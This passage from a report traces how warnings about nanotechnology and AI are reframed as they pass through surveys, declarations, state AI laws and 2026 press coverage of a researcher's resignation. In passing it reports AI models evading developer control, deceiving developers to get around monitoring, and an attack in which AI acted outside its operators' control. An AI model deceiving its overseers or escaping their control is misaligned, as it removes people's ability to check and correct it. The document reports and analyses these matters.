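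Scientists were more optimistic than the public about the benefits, while the public was more worried about five of the seven risks in the survey, including lost privacy and lost jobs. The exceptions were pollution and new health problems. The table's figures on those two risks come from University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech's health, environment impacts worry scientists*, and its figures on robots come from a National Nanotechnology Initiative summary.

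| Share who saw a risk of | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| New human health problems | over 30% | 20% |
| More pollution | 20% | 15% |
| Self-replicating robots | about 5% | about 10% |

With samples of this size, chance alone would produce a gap of 4.7 points or more on pollution about one time in twenty, so that gap is borderline evidence of a real difference. The evidence for a difference on health is much stronger. Robots, the danger that had made insiders so anxious, worried the fewest people.

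The result reversed the pattern of nuclear power and GM food, where scientists usually saw less risk than the public. Scheufele explained that the scientists were pointing to a lack of research, not to known problems. He and his colleagues denied that the public should be more alarmed, but ended by suggesting that scientists might have to explain why it should be.

Other researchers reached the opposite conclusion. Siegrist, Wiek and colleagues (2007), in *Risks and nanotechnology*, found that the Swiss public was more worried than experts, but they compared 375 lay people with only 46 experts. A later survey, *Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders*, also found more concern among the public. According to that paper, Ho and colleagues used the same two American surveys as Scheufele but reported that the public saw greater risks and fewer benefits. Both reports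 can be right, because Ho's concerns nanotechnology overall and Scheufele's concerns health and pollution. A journalist could therefore have cited the same surveys to report that scientists were either more or less worried than the public.

### When balanced information divides people

Polls had shown that the people who knew most about nanotechnology were the most likely to think it safe. Many commentators inferred that learning more would reassure the rest of the public. Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and colleagues tested this in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009). They gave some of 1,862 American adults balanced information about risks and benefits, and compared them with a control group that received none.

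The information divided people according to their values. Those with pro-commerce values tended to conclude that the benefits outweighed the risks, while those with egalitarian or communitarian values, who were readier to blame industry for inequality and pollution, tended to conclude the opposite. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) adds that people with pro-commerce values were also more likely to already know about nanotechnology. That explains the polls, because enthusiasm for technology leads people to read about it.

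A research brief from Pew Charitable Trusts (2009) reports that about 80 percent of its sample had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet 90 percent immediately had a view on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Pidgeon and colleagues, however, report that an average of 44 percent were unsure across nine surveys. The difference may depend on how readily a questionnaire lets people say they are unsure. Opinions formed as quickly as those in the Pew sample probably reflect people's general attitudes more than anything about nanotechnology.

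The experiment tested a single exposure to written arguments. Longer discussions did not reliably divide people in the same way. After several hours of deliberation in one of the earliest American studies, most participants thought the benefits outweighed the risks. In other projects, people remained ambivalent and distrusted government and industry.

### A quiet public and slow rules

Public engagement probably did not prevent a backlash, since it could hardly have calmed people who had never heard of nanotechnology. Pidgeon and colleagues report that Satterfield and colleagues pooled 11 surveys from 2002 to 2009 and found that more than half of the respondents knew "nothing at all" about the subject. In *Envisioning Emerging Nanotechnologies*, Priest, Lane and Greenhalgh followed a panel of South Carolina citizens for three years and concluded that nanotechnology's risks had not entered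 public consciousness. They classed it as an attenuated hazard, in the framework's terms.

The calm has simpler explanations than successful outreach. British and American newspapers printed very little about nanotechnology's health and environmental risks, and much more about its benefits. Environmental groups mostly stayed in discussions with industry. There was also no serious accident. In 2006 a German bathroom cleaner called Magic Nano made some users ill, but investigators blamed the aerosol, and the product may have contained no nanomaterial at all.

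Shoppers were also less likely to notice nanotechnology in product descriptions. In November 2006 an environmental group asked the US Environmental Protection Agency to regulate products containing silver nanoparticles. Amazon and Sharper Image then removed references to nanotechnology from their descriptions of such products. British supermarkets had removed GM ingredients during the GM scare, but these retailers changed only the descriptions. Siegrist and Keller, whose experiment Pidgeon and colleagues review, found that a nanotechnology label made people see more risk and less benefit, so sellers had a commercial reason to drop it.

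Officials accepted that nanoparticles might be toxic long before they wrote detailed rules. Britain began a voluntary reporting scheme in 2006. The US Environmental Protection Agency did not require manufacturers to report on nanoscale materials until 2017, and the EU's chemicals law had no specific information requirements for them until 2020, sixteen years after the Royal Society's advice. *Scientists versus Regulators* (Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues, 2014) notes that policy depended heavily on expert opinion because the risks were still uncertain. Missing toxicity data can explain much of the delay, but governments also had less reason to hurry without public pressure.

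Nerlich (2018) recalled that the nanotechnology debate began with extreme hype and extreme fear and then fizzled out, and saw similar extremes emerging over AI. One difference was that the public already seemed quite aware of AI. Another is that nanotechnology's leaders disowned the man who had warned of catastrophe, whereas some people who run AI companies give such warnings themselves.

The table sets nanotechnology beside the two earlier cases. Its last row lists the policies that followed, whether or not the retelling caused them.

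| | Climate change | GM crops | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was more worried | Scientists, compared with much of the American press and government in the 1990s; by 2018 some campaigners went further than the scientists | The European public and much of its press, compared with most scientific bodies | Leading American researchers about health and pollution; the public about privacy, jobs and most other risks |
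| What dropped out in retelling | In the 1990s, the extent of scientific agreement; in 2018, the conditions behind the "12-year deadline" | That Pusztai's potatoes were never meant for sale and that his experiments were weak | Drexler's conditions for grey goo, and later his warning about weapons |
| Which frame won | In American newspapers, a dispute between two sides, and later a problem that people cause | In Britain, food safety; in EU rules, labelling and the right to refuse | Useful new materials, with toxicity as the respectable concern |
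| Which policies opened or closed | The US Senate opposed a treaty exempting developing countries in 1997; Britain adopted net zero in 2019; Congress passed a climate law in 2022 | EU approvals stopped from 1998 to 2004; labelling rules came in 2003 and national bans on cultivation from 2015 | Congress funded research, including social research, and dropped the study of molecular manufacturing; detailed rules on nanoparticles came slowly |

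## AI policy from 2023 to mid-2026

In the spring of 2023, leading AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies signed public warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe. By November, governments had used similar language in a joint declaration, but by early 2025 some of them were avoiding that language. Declarations, statutes and veto messages are public, so anyone can check which parts of the warnings they adopted.

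### A letter and a sentence

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) came out on 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signers, eventually more than 31,000, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, with a government moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. They said they were not calling for a pause on AI development in general.

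The letter gives more detail about its proposals than about the danger it warns of. It raises its worst outcome only as a question, whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and gives no probability or date. The proposals include new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, audits and legal liability. No leading laboratory paused. Some of the less dramatic proposals appeared in later rules, such as President Biden's reporting requirement for very large training runs, but those ideas were older than the letter, so the resemblance does not prove that the letter influenced the rules.

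The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May. Its signers hold, in one 22-word sentence, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority alongside" dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center, an American nonprofit, explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement would help. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told the New York Times that keeping the statement short united experts who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*.

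Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the statement, though they had not signed the pause letter. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of Congress, also signed it.

The sentence names an outcome but gives no probability, conditions, time frame, degree of confidence or reasons. In this case, the experts cut the hedges before any reporter saw them. Koçak and colleagues analyzed the arguments of podcast guests and found that pessimistic conclusions about AI rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, 5.85 against 5.47 on average. The sentence includes none of those premises for a reader who suspects hype or panic to examine, and it proposes no rule for a legislator to write.

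The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, then strengthened its claim in the headline of the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which announced a "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* made much the same change. The signers had compared the priority of the risks, not their size. A city can give fire and flood equal priority without believing that they are equally likely.

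### Bletchley Park

Eight days after the extinction statement, British prime minister Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. The timing suggests that the warnings helped prompt it. But Sunak also wanted Britain to become a centre of the AI industry and its regulation, and ChatGPT had already drawn ministers' attention to AI.

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The declaration does not contain the word "extinction". The governments warned that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and named intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control" as possible sources. They acknowledged that nobody fully understood the models' capabilities, and said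 that cybersecurity and biotechnology concerned them most. The declaration therefore had more conditions than the experts' sentence and stated its uncertainty more clearly. Retelling a warning can restore its qualifications, at least when the text needs the agreement of both the United States and China.

It probably helped that the declaration was not binding. Its signatories also promised to consider a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. The summit's lasting products were Britain's AI Safety Institute and the review that became the International AI Safety Report. The government described both to the UK Parliament that year. The institute could test models that companies chose to share, but it could not compel access to others. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies made further voluntary safety commitments.

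Biden's executive order, which he signed two days before the summit, was the only measure that autumn with legal force. It required companies to report their largest training runs. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders, and Donald Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

### Paris

Three weeks later, governments met again in Paris for what the French hosts had renamed the AI Action Summit. The final statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), deals with access to AI, open models, jobs and energy use. One paragraph praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but the statement contains nothing about catastrophic harm or loss of control.

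Fifty-eight countries signed the statement, including China, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain did not. A British spokesman said the statement did not do enough to address national security and added, "This is not about the U.S." (Newsday, 2025). The United States seems to have objected for nearly the opposite reason, that Europeans wanted too much regulation. In *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention'*, Adamson and Madhani (2025) described a three-way split between the United States, Europe and China, all of which had signed the same text at Bletchley.

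Vice President JD Vance gave the American view in a speech on 11 February, transcribed in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," he said, but "to talk about AI opportunity". He thought conferences like the one he was addressing were often "too risk averse", and said that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

Vance used a panic reading and a version of the hype reading in the same speech. He said the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He also warned that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent (video on Dailymotion). Eight months later, David Sacks made the same charge of regulatory capture against Anthropic by name.

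Vance did not quote any experts. He changed the subject instead, which is framing in Entman's sense. Coverage can drop the qualifications from sceptics' speeches as well as from experts' warnings. Vance also said that he was not dismissing all safety concerns, but The Spectator's introduction to *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* left this out and led with the "hand-wringing" line.

Party control explains the policy change better than the frame does. The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal Biden's order, so the speech announced a policy that voters had chosen, or at least accepted, in the election three months earlier. Rivalry with China had also grown more urgent, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model close to the best American ones in January. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called the speech a "much-needed paradigm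 shift", but this shows only that the Chamber wanted the change.

With the summit, governments lost a regular meeting about catastrophic risk. They lost no legal powers, because the earlier summits had created none. India called the next summit, in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit.

### Two institutes change their names

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. At the same time, the government announced a new team on criminal misuse and an agreement with Anthropic on economic opportunities. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

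The documents do not show Britain following Vance away from concern about catastrophic risk. Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament that the International AI Safety Report obliged ministers to consider risks that come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, according to a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). He added that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, so his statement kept both the warning about control and its uncertainty.

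The government dropped bias from the institute's work. According to Fortune (2025), it stressed that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", while the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security from the start. Kyle insisted that the work "won't change", but The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, was "deeply concerned". Critics of extinction warnings often fear that such talk will push present harms off the official agenda. Here a present harm was dropped, but in favour of national security, a frame that covers both terrorists' use of chatbots and AI systems that escape control.

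In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had founded in 2023, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". His department told the centre to focus on "demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to oppose burdensome foreign rules on American technology.

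The word "demonstrable" mattered more than the centre's new name because it let officials keep the parts of the safety agenda that the security agencies cared about and leave out loss of control, for which the evidence in mid-2025 still came mostly from laboratory experiments and forecasts. The centre's legal position hardly changed, since it went on testing models under voluntary agreements. The larger legal change had come five months earlier, when Trump cancelled Biden's order and removed a legal duty.

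### Two California bills and a New York act

State legislators went further than any summit. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener to prevent "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, another Wiener bill on the same subject. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

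| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE Act (as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for companies earning over $500 million a year | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Required, with an outside audit every year | Required and published | Required and published |
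| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban | The legislature's version had a ban; the amendments removed it |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | A share of the model's computing cost: 10%, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

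In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised it for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

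SB 53 has the same weakness. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and narrowed the heaviest duties further, to companies with large revenues. If Newsom's stated reason for his earlier veto had been decisive, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. In his defense, a threshold arguably matters less in a law that mostly requires disclosure, and SB 53 does tell a state agency to review its definitions every year. But the table suggests a simpler explanation, that he signed SB 53 because it no longer had the requirements that could have stopped a company from releasing a product.

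Framing did play a part in the veto. Twelve days earlier, Newsom asked at a business conference which AI risks were "demonstrable" and which were "hypothetical", and said that he could not solve for everything. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, had objected that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and neglected harms such as misinformation and discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi tested this distraction argument on the public and found little evidence for it, but it served as a reason for legislators to vote no.

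Lobbying is the stronger explanation, though, because it targeted the provisions that disappeared. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all opposed SB 1047, whereas Anthropic cautiously favoured its final version and endorsed SB 53 outright. Newsom's veto message mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Party control cannot explain why he vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, since Democrats controlled the legislature both times.

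Lobbying weakened the penalties in SB 53 more than it weakened the expert warning. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Its list of causes includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. Companies must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. These provisions give legal consequences to outcomes and conditions close to those that Bengio and colleagues describe. The law gives California the power to demand information, but not to prevent a release.

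New York's legislators had voted for a stricter bill in June 2025, with penalties of up to 10 million dollars for a first violation and 30 million for later ones. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced it would spend against the bill's author, Alex Bores, in his race for Congress.

### Overriding the states

The House had meanwhile tried to block state laws like these through *preemption*, in which a federal law overrides state law on the same subject. In May 2025 it passed a budget bill that would have kept states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

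Party control cannot explain that vote, because Republicans controlled the Senate, and industry had lobbied for the opposite result. Arguments about children, livelihoods and states' rights defeated the clause, not warnings of extinction. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew from a compromise because she thought it would leave children and musicians unprotected, and Republican governors objected to losing their authority. This is broadly consistent with Trippenbach and colleagues' message tests that October.

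A second attempt, in that year's defence bill, also failed. Trump then signed an executive order in December telling Sacks and the White House science adviser to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework to Congress, and Andreessen Horowitz soon published its own proposal, according to *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Toscano and Stone (2026) for the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

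The order justified this mainly by rivalry, describing a race with "adversaries" that American companies could not win under cumbersome regulation. It did not call AI warnings hype or panic. The only state law it criticised by name was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which it said might force AI models to produce false results. It also set up a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. These powers are limited because a president cannot repeal a state law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order. In March 2026 the White House published an outline that again asked Congress to override state AI laws, with exceptions such as child protection. The state laws still stood in September, when the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter from the lawmakers who led the drafting of the three they called the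 strongest.

The administration was more willing to accept restrictions on AI when the federal government imposed them and they concerned national security. In 2026 the Commerce Department sent a letter to a handful of AI companies. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 21*, interpreted it as a move "toward control" and compared it to the government's attempt in the 1990s to treat strong encryption as a munition.

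### How AI became a party issue

Trump's order singled out a law about discrimination, which fits the findings of the political scientists Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff. In *How new issues become polarized* (*Policy & Internet*, 2026), they ask why American legislators of both parties cooperated on AI before 2022 and what threatened that cooperation. They propose four "partisan triggers": how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy field the issue is attached to.

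Idaho is the clearest case of framing shaping policy. In 2019 a Republican legislator, Greg Chaney, sponsored a bill on the software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased, and opponents replied that the problem was speculative. Chaney then stressed that nobody could see how the software weighed its factors. He dropped the requirement to show that the tools were free of bias but kept the one for public access, and the bill passed unanimously. The American Bail Coalition was an important ally. Its members sell bail insurance and stood to lose business if judges released more people on the software's advice.

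The Illinois and Colorado cases show much the same sensitivity:

- Illinois legislators of both parties agreed in 2019 that employers must tell applicants when AI assesses their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against making certain employers report applicants' race.
- Colorado's 2021 law on insurance pricing, which centred on racial discrimination, passed on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations testified against it or asked for major changes, twelve civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and no academics appeared.
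- A stricter Colorado law on facial recognition in 2022 won some Republican votes. Six academics supported it, and the software's makers had few allies among the schools and police forces that would use it.

Jacobson and colleagues call the tactic behind some of these successes *subsystem shopping*, in which sponsors present an issue as belonging to whichever policy field is least divided. Colorado's sponsors, for instance, put schools and police in the same bill so that it was not purely about crime.

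The researchers also surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. Sixty-five percent wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties, and 73 percent considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. But 67 percent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Only 129 of 7,355 legislators responded, about 43 of them Democrats, so the Democratic figure could easily be off by 14 points. The 29-point gap is too large to attribute to chance, but it may still reflect which legislators chose to respond.

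On this evidence, a warning about loss of control ought to be a good candidate for agreement between the parties because, unlike racial bias, it concerns a new problem that is not identified with either party. Agreeing on a remedy would be harder, since a warning this serious seems to call for formal regulation, which far fewer Republican than Democratic legislators favoured. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, with their disclosure rules and modest fines, look like the "soft" tools on which the researchers found agreement was easiest. The researchers suspect that such agreement can be a "pseudo-consensus", in which one side hopes to build on a weak law and the other hopes to stop there.

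All the study's cases, however, date from before ChatGPT's release and are laws that passed, so it cannot show why any bill failed. None concerns extinction. Its claim of later polarisation rests on events such as the Paris speech rather than on measurement. Other sources also suggest polarisation. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* found Republicans far more favourable to AI than Democrats, and many Republicans cited competition with China. The Washington Times (2026) reported a poll on company reputations in which the two parties viewed AI firms about equally in 2024, but two years later Democrats had almost no favourable view of them.

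Sceptics of Big Tech and sceptics of big government can both believe a warning about AI, even if they disagree about regulation and who should be trusted to deal with the risk.

### The option to slow down

By July 2026 some of the companies' staff were asking for government help. The statement *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatures from employees of firms including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Amodei was among them. A saved copy of the list shows that 267 of these first signers were anonymous. A day later the statement had 1,224 signatures, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

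Its wording is far more careful than that of 2023. The signers wrote that leading companies believed they "could be close" to automating AI research, and that it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. They concluded that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece 2026). They asked the US government to help create the means of slowing down but, unlike the signers of the pause letter, did not ask anyone to stop.

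Press coverage mostly kept the statement's condition. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that the tools were for use "if it ever becomes necessary", though the headline used the phrase "slowdown plan". Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described a brake for use if AI began to advance beyond human control. The statement's own condition was broader and milder, a need for more time. Readers of either article would still have known that the signers wanted the option to slow down, whereas most readers learned less about the pause letter's exceptions.

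AI companies disagreed about policy, so any account that attributes federal AI policy to "the industry" has to specify which part of it. On the day the statement appeared, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that widely available "personal superintelligence" was the safeguard against a future run by a few companies and governments. Four days earlier Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had publicised an open letter in favour of openly available models, signed by Meta and Microsoft, in opposition to a possible federal ban on Chinese ones. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that Brockman also made clear, without quite saying so, that he disliked such a ban, and that he had become a leading Trump donor by giving 26 million dollars to a campaign group.

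Altman tried to align himself with both the signers and the White House. He told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the statement, and Axios reported that he had talked to the White House about building tools for pacing AI development in case the government ever needed them. At the beginning of August, the tools were still only under discussion, and the signers wanted international ones, which raised the problem of getting China to cooperate. A slowdown that bound only American companies would face the same argument about international rivalry that Trump's order had used against the states.

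## The September 2026 resignation and the response in Washington

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in a seven-post thread on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when it learns from a very large body of text. The first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). By the end of the month, the heads of several large technology companies had signed an accord at the White House and a Republican senator had blocked an AI safety bill. By early December, Congress had still not passed a law on the dangers Coxon described.

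The thread, the coverage and much of the response are public, so anyone can trace this warning nearly all the way from its source to the Senate floor.

### What the headlines changed

Coxon wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He named an outcome and a date, but no probability beyond "could". He gave the conditions in other posts, where he described companies racing because each thinks nobody else will act responsibly. As remedies, he proposed agreements between American companies to pace development and perhaps "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities" to prevent a global race.

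Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on aligning AI with human intentions, replied that Coxon was correct. He said his personal estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone "within the next decade" was more than 10 percent, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

The date Coxon gave was a little over four years away, and Hubinger's was ten years away. If the chance of extinction is exactly 10 percent over ten years and the risk is the same each year, the chance of surviving the 4.3 years to the end of 2030 is 0.9^0.43, or about 0.956, so the chance of extinction by then is a little over 4 percent. The short description attached to paddo's post gives Hubinger's figure as "over 10% this decade", although the post itself quotes him correctly. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* also opens with three researchers, including Hubinger,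 warning about "this decade".

Headlines used one of the two dates, mixed the two warnings, or left the date out. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) used Coxon's date. *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) attributed Hubinger's date to Coxon. Raw Story's *AI whistleblowers sound blaring alarm for end-of-decade doom* (2026) combined Coxon's date with Hubinger's words. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) left out the date, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) left out extinction as well. The table also includes *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP in The New Indian Express, and *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People.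 This Is Not Okay*, a blog post by the computer scientist Cal Newport.

| Source | Speaker | Outcome | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's thread | A pretraining researcher, on what "the people building AI" believe | "could kill us all" | "by the end of the decade" | Original |
| Hubinger's reply | The head of alignment science | "could kill all humans" | "within the next decade" | Original; adds "I personally think it is >10%" |
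| Forlini | "ex-Anthropic researcher" | "could kill us all" | "by 2030" | Colleagues' belief becomes Coxon's own claim |
| Leong | "Safety Researcher" | "Could Kill All Humans" | "By 2036" | Wrong job; Hubinger's date without his probability |
| Raw Story | "AI whistleblowers" | "Could kill all humans!" | "end-of-decade" | Adds "doom"; mixes two people's statements |
| The New Indian Express | "Anthropic researcher" and "safety executive" | "could kill us" | "by decade-end" | Quotation marks around words Coxon did not write |
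| TechSpot | "Anthropic researcher" | "could end in human extinction" | None | Drops the date; keeps the race as the cause |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | "Anthropic worker" | "gambling with our lives" | None | Drops extinction |
| Newport | "Anthropic" | "Threatened to Kill Billions" | None | A warning becomes a threat; "could" disappears |

These seven headlines are a selection, so they cannot show how common each change was. None of them gives a probability. A CBS News headline outside the selection included "more than 10%" but left out the ten-year time frame.

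Every headline in the table that mentions killing or extinction keeps "could", apart from Newport's. The headlines mostly kept the main hedge, then, but left out whose belief it was. This matters because Coxon's claim was about his colleagues' opinions, which reporters could check by asking them, and several colleagues confirmed it. Nobody could check in the same way whether AI will be able to kill everyone by 2030.

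The labels given to Coxon changed how much authority he seemed to have. "Safety researcher" suggests he studied the danger for a living, which he did not. Leong also described him as "leading" pretraining at both companies, though Coxon claimed only to have done research there. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) called him an engineer. "Whistleblower" implies he disclosed secret wrongdoing, but Forlini quotes the journalist Ian Krietzberg, who objected that everything Coxon revealed was already public.

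One retelling weakened the warning and was arguably more accurate as a result. In the Associated Press report *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Huamani (2026) attributed the fear to "some working on AI development". Coxon had referred to "the people building AI", but the weaker wording fits his thread as a whole, because he wrote in his next post that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized" the stakes.

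Forlini mainly complained that Coxon offered no evidence and nothing for regulators to act on. The complaint about evidence is fair. But Forlini's article quotes Coxon's appeal to fellow researchers and leaves out his sentences about pacing agreements and a temporary ban, so its readers would conclude that he had no policy to propose.

Newport writes that Anthropic's employees "declared that they have no interest in stopping", but neither of the replies he quotes contains such a declaration. He is more careful about the technology. He thinks the danger is confined to agents with hacking tools, few safety checks, no guardrails on the underlying model and permission to run for days without supervision. He argues that AI companies could stop building these agents with almost no effect on their projected revenue. Newport does not believe that such agents can become superintelligent, yet he suggests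 that Congress should act. He rejects the extinction warning but does not conclude that the companies are safe, a position missing from both the hype and panic readings.

### Softening at the source

Coxon also accused experts of distorting their own warnings. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. In the social amplification framework, this is attenuation at the first station, before any journalist is involved. Jonathan Shanklin suspected that the scientists who wrote the IPCC's reports did something similar.

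The evidence for Coxon's accusation is thin, since he named nobody. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, supported part of it by writing that more senior employees are generally more concerned. But some of the people best placed to soften their words had not done so. Dario Amodei has publicly put the chance of AI destroying humanity as high as 25 percent. According to Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, Hubinger had posted such warnings for years, and in a 2022 talk he guessed that a model that thought it could kill us would do so. (Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic.) Few people were listening to Hubinger before September.

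Coxon's thread was blunter than the interview he gave the next day. In it, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners in future. He also called the word "doom" "kind of silly". Someone who read only the thread would have missed the difference between present and expected misconduct, and no reporter was responsible for that omission.

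The interview also makes Coxon's motives harder to judge. He left Anthropic after only four months, two months before his shares would have vested, but he still held shares in OpenAI. If warnings of extinction raise the value of AI companies, as the hype reading supposes, he still had something to gain. If they frighten investors away, both his resignation and his warning went against his financial interest.

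### Why this warning spread

Coxon's message was not new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with several resignations and statements since 2023. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, his warning that the world was "in peril" drew about one million. Coxon's post had about 28 times as many views as Leike's, and Hubinger's reply had 41 million.

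X can count the same person more than once in a post's views, so Huamani claimed more than anyone knew in reporting that the posts reached "more than 100 million people overnight." Views also do not show agreement. By paddo's count, users had reposted Coxon's first post 164,000 times, or about once per thousand views. Sharma's had about 5,000 reposts in two days, or five per thousand. Coxon's lower rate is not surprising, since such a large audience was bound to include many people with little interest in AI, but it suggests that most people who saw the post passed over it.

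Lichtenberg's first explanation is anger over data centres, which polls showed turning into majority opposition in February and March 2026. Leike resigned before this backlash, and Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning. Newton and Forlini also credit the attack on Hugging Face, which gave people a concrete example of AI acting outside its operators' control. Both explanations fit the dates of the resignations, but the July statement by more than 1,100 AI company employees came after both the shift in the polls and the attack, and Lichtenberg lists it among the episodes that had less effect.

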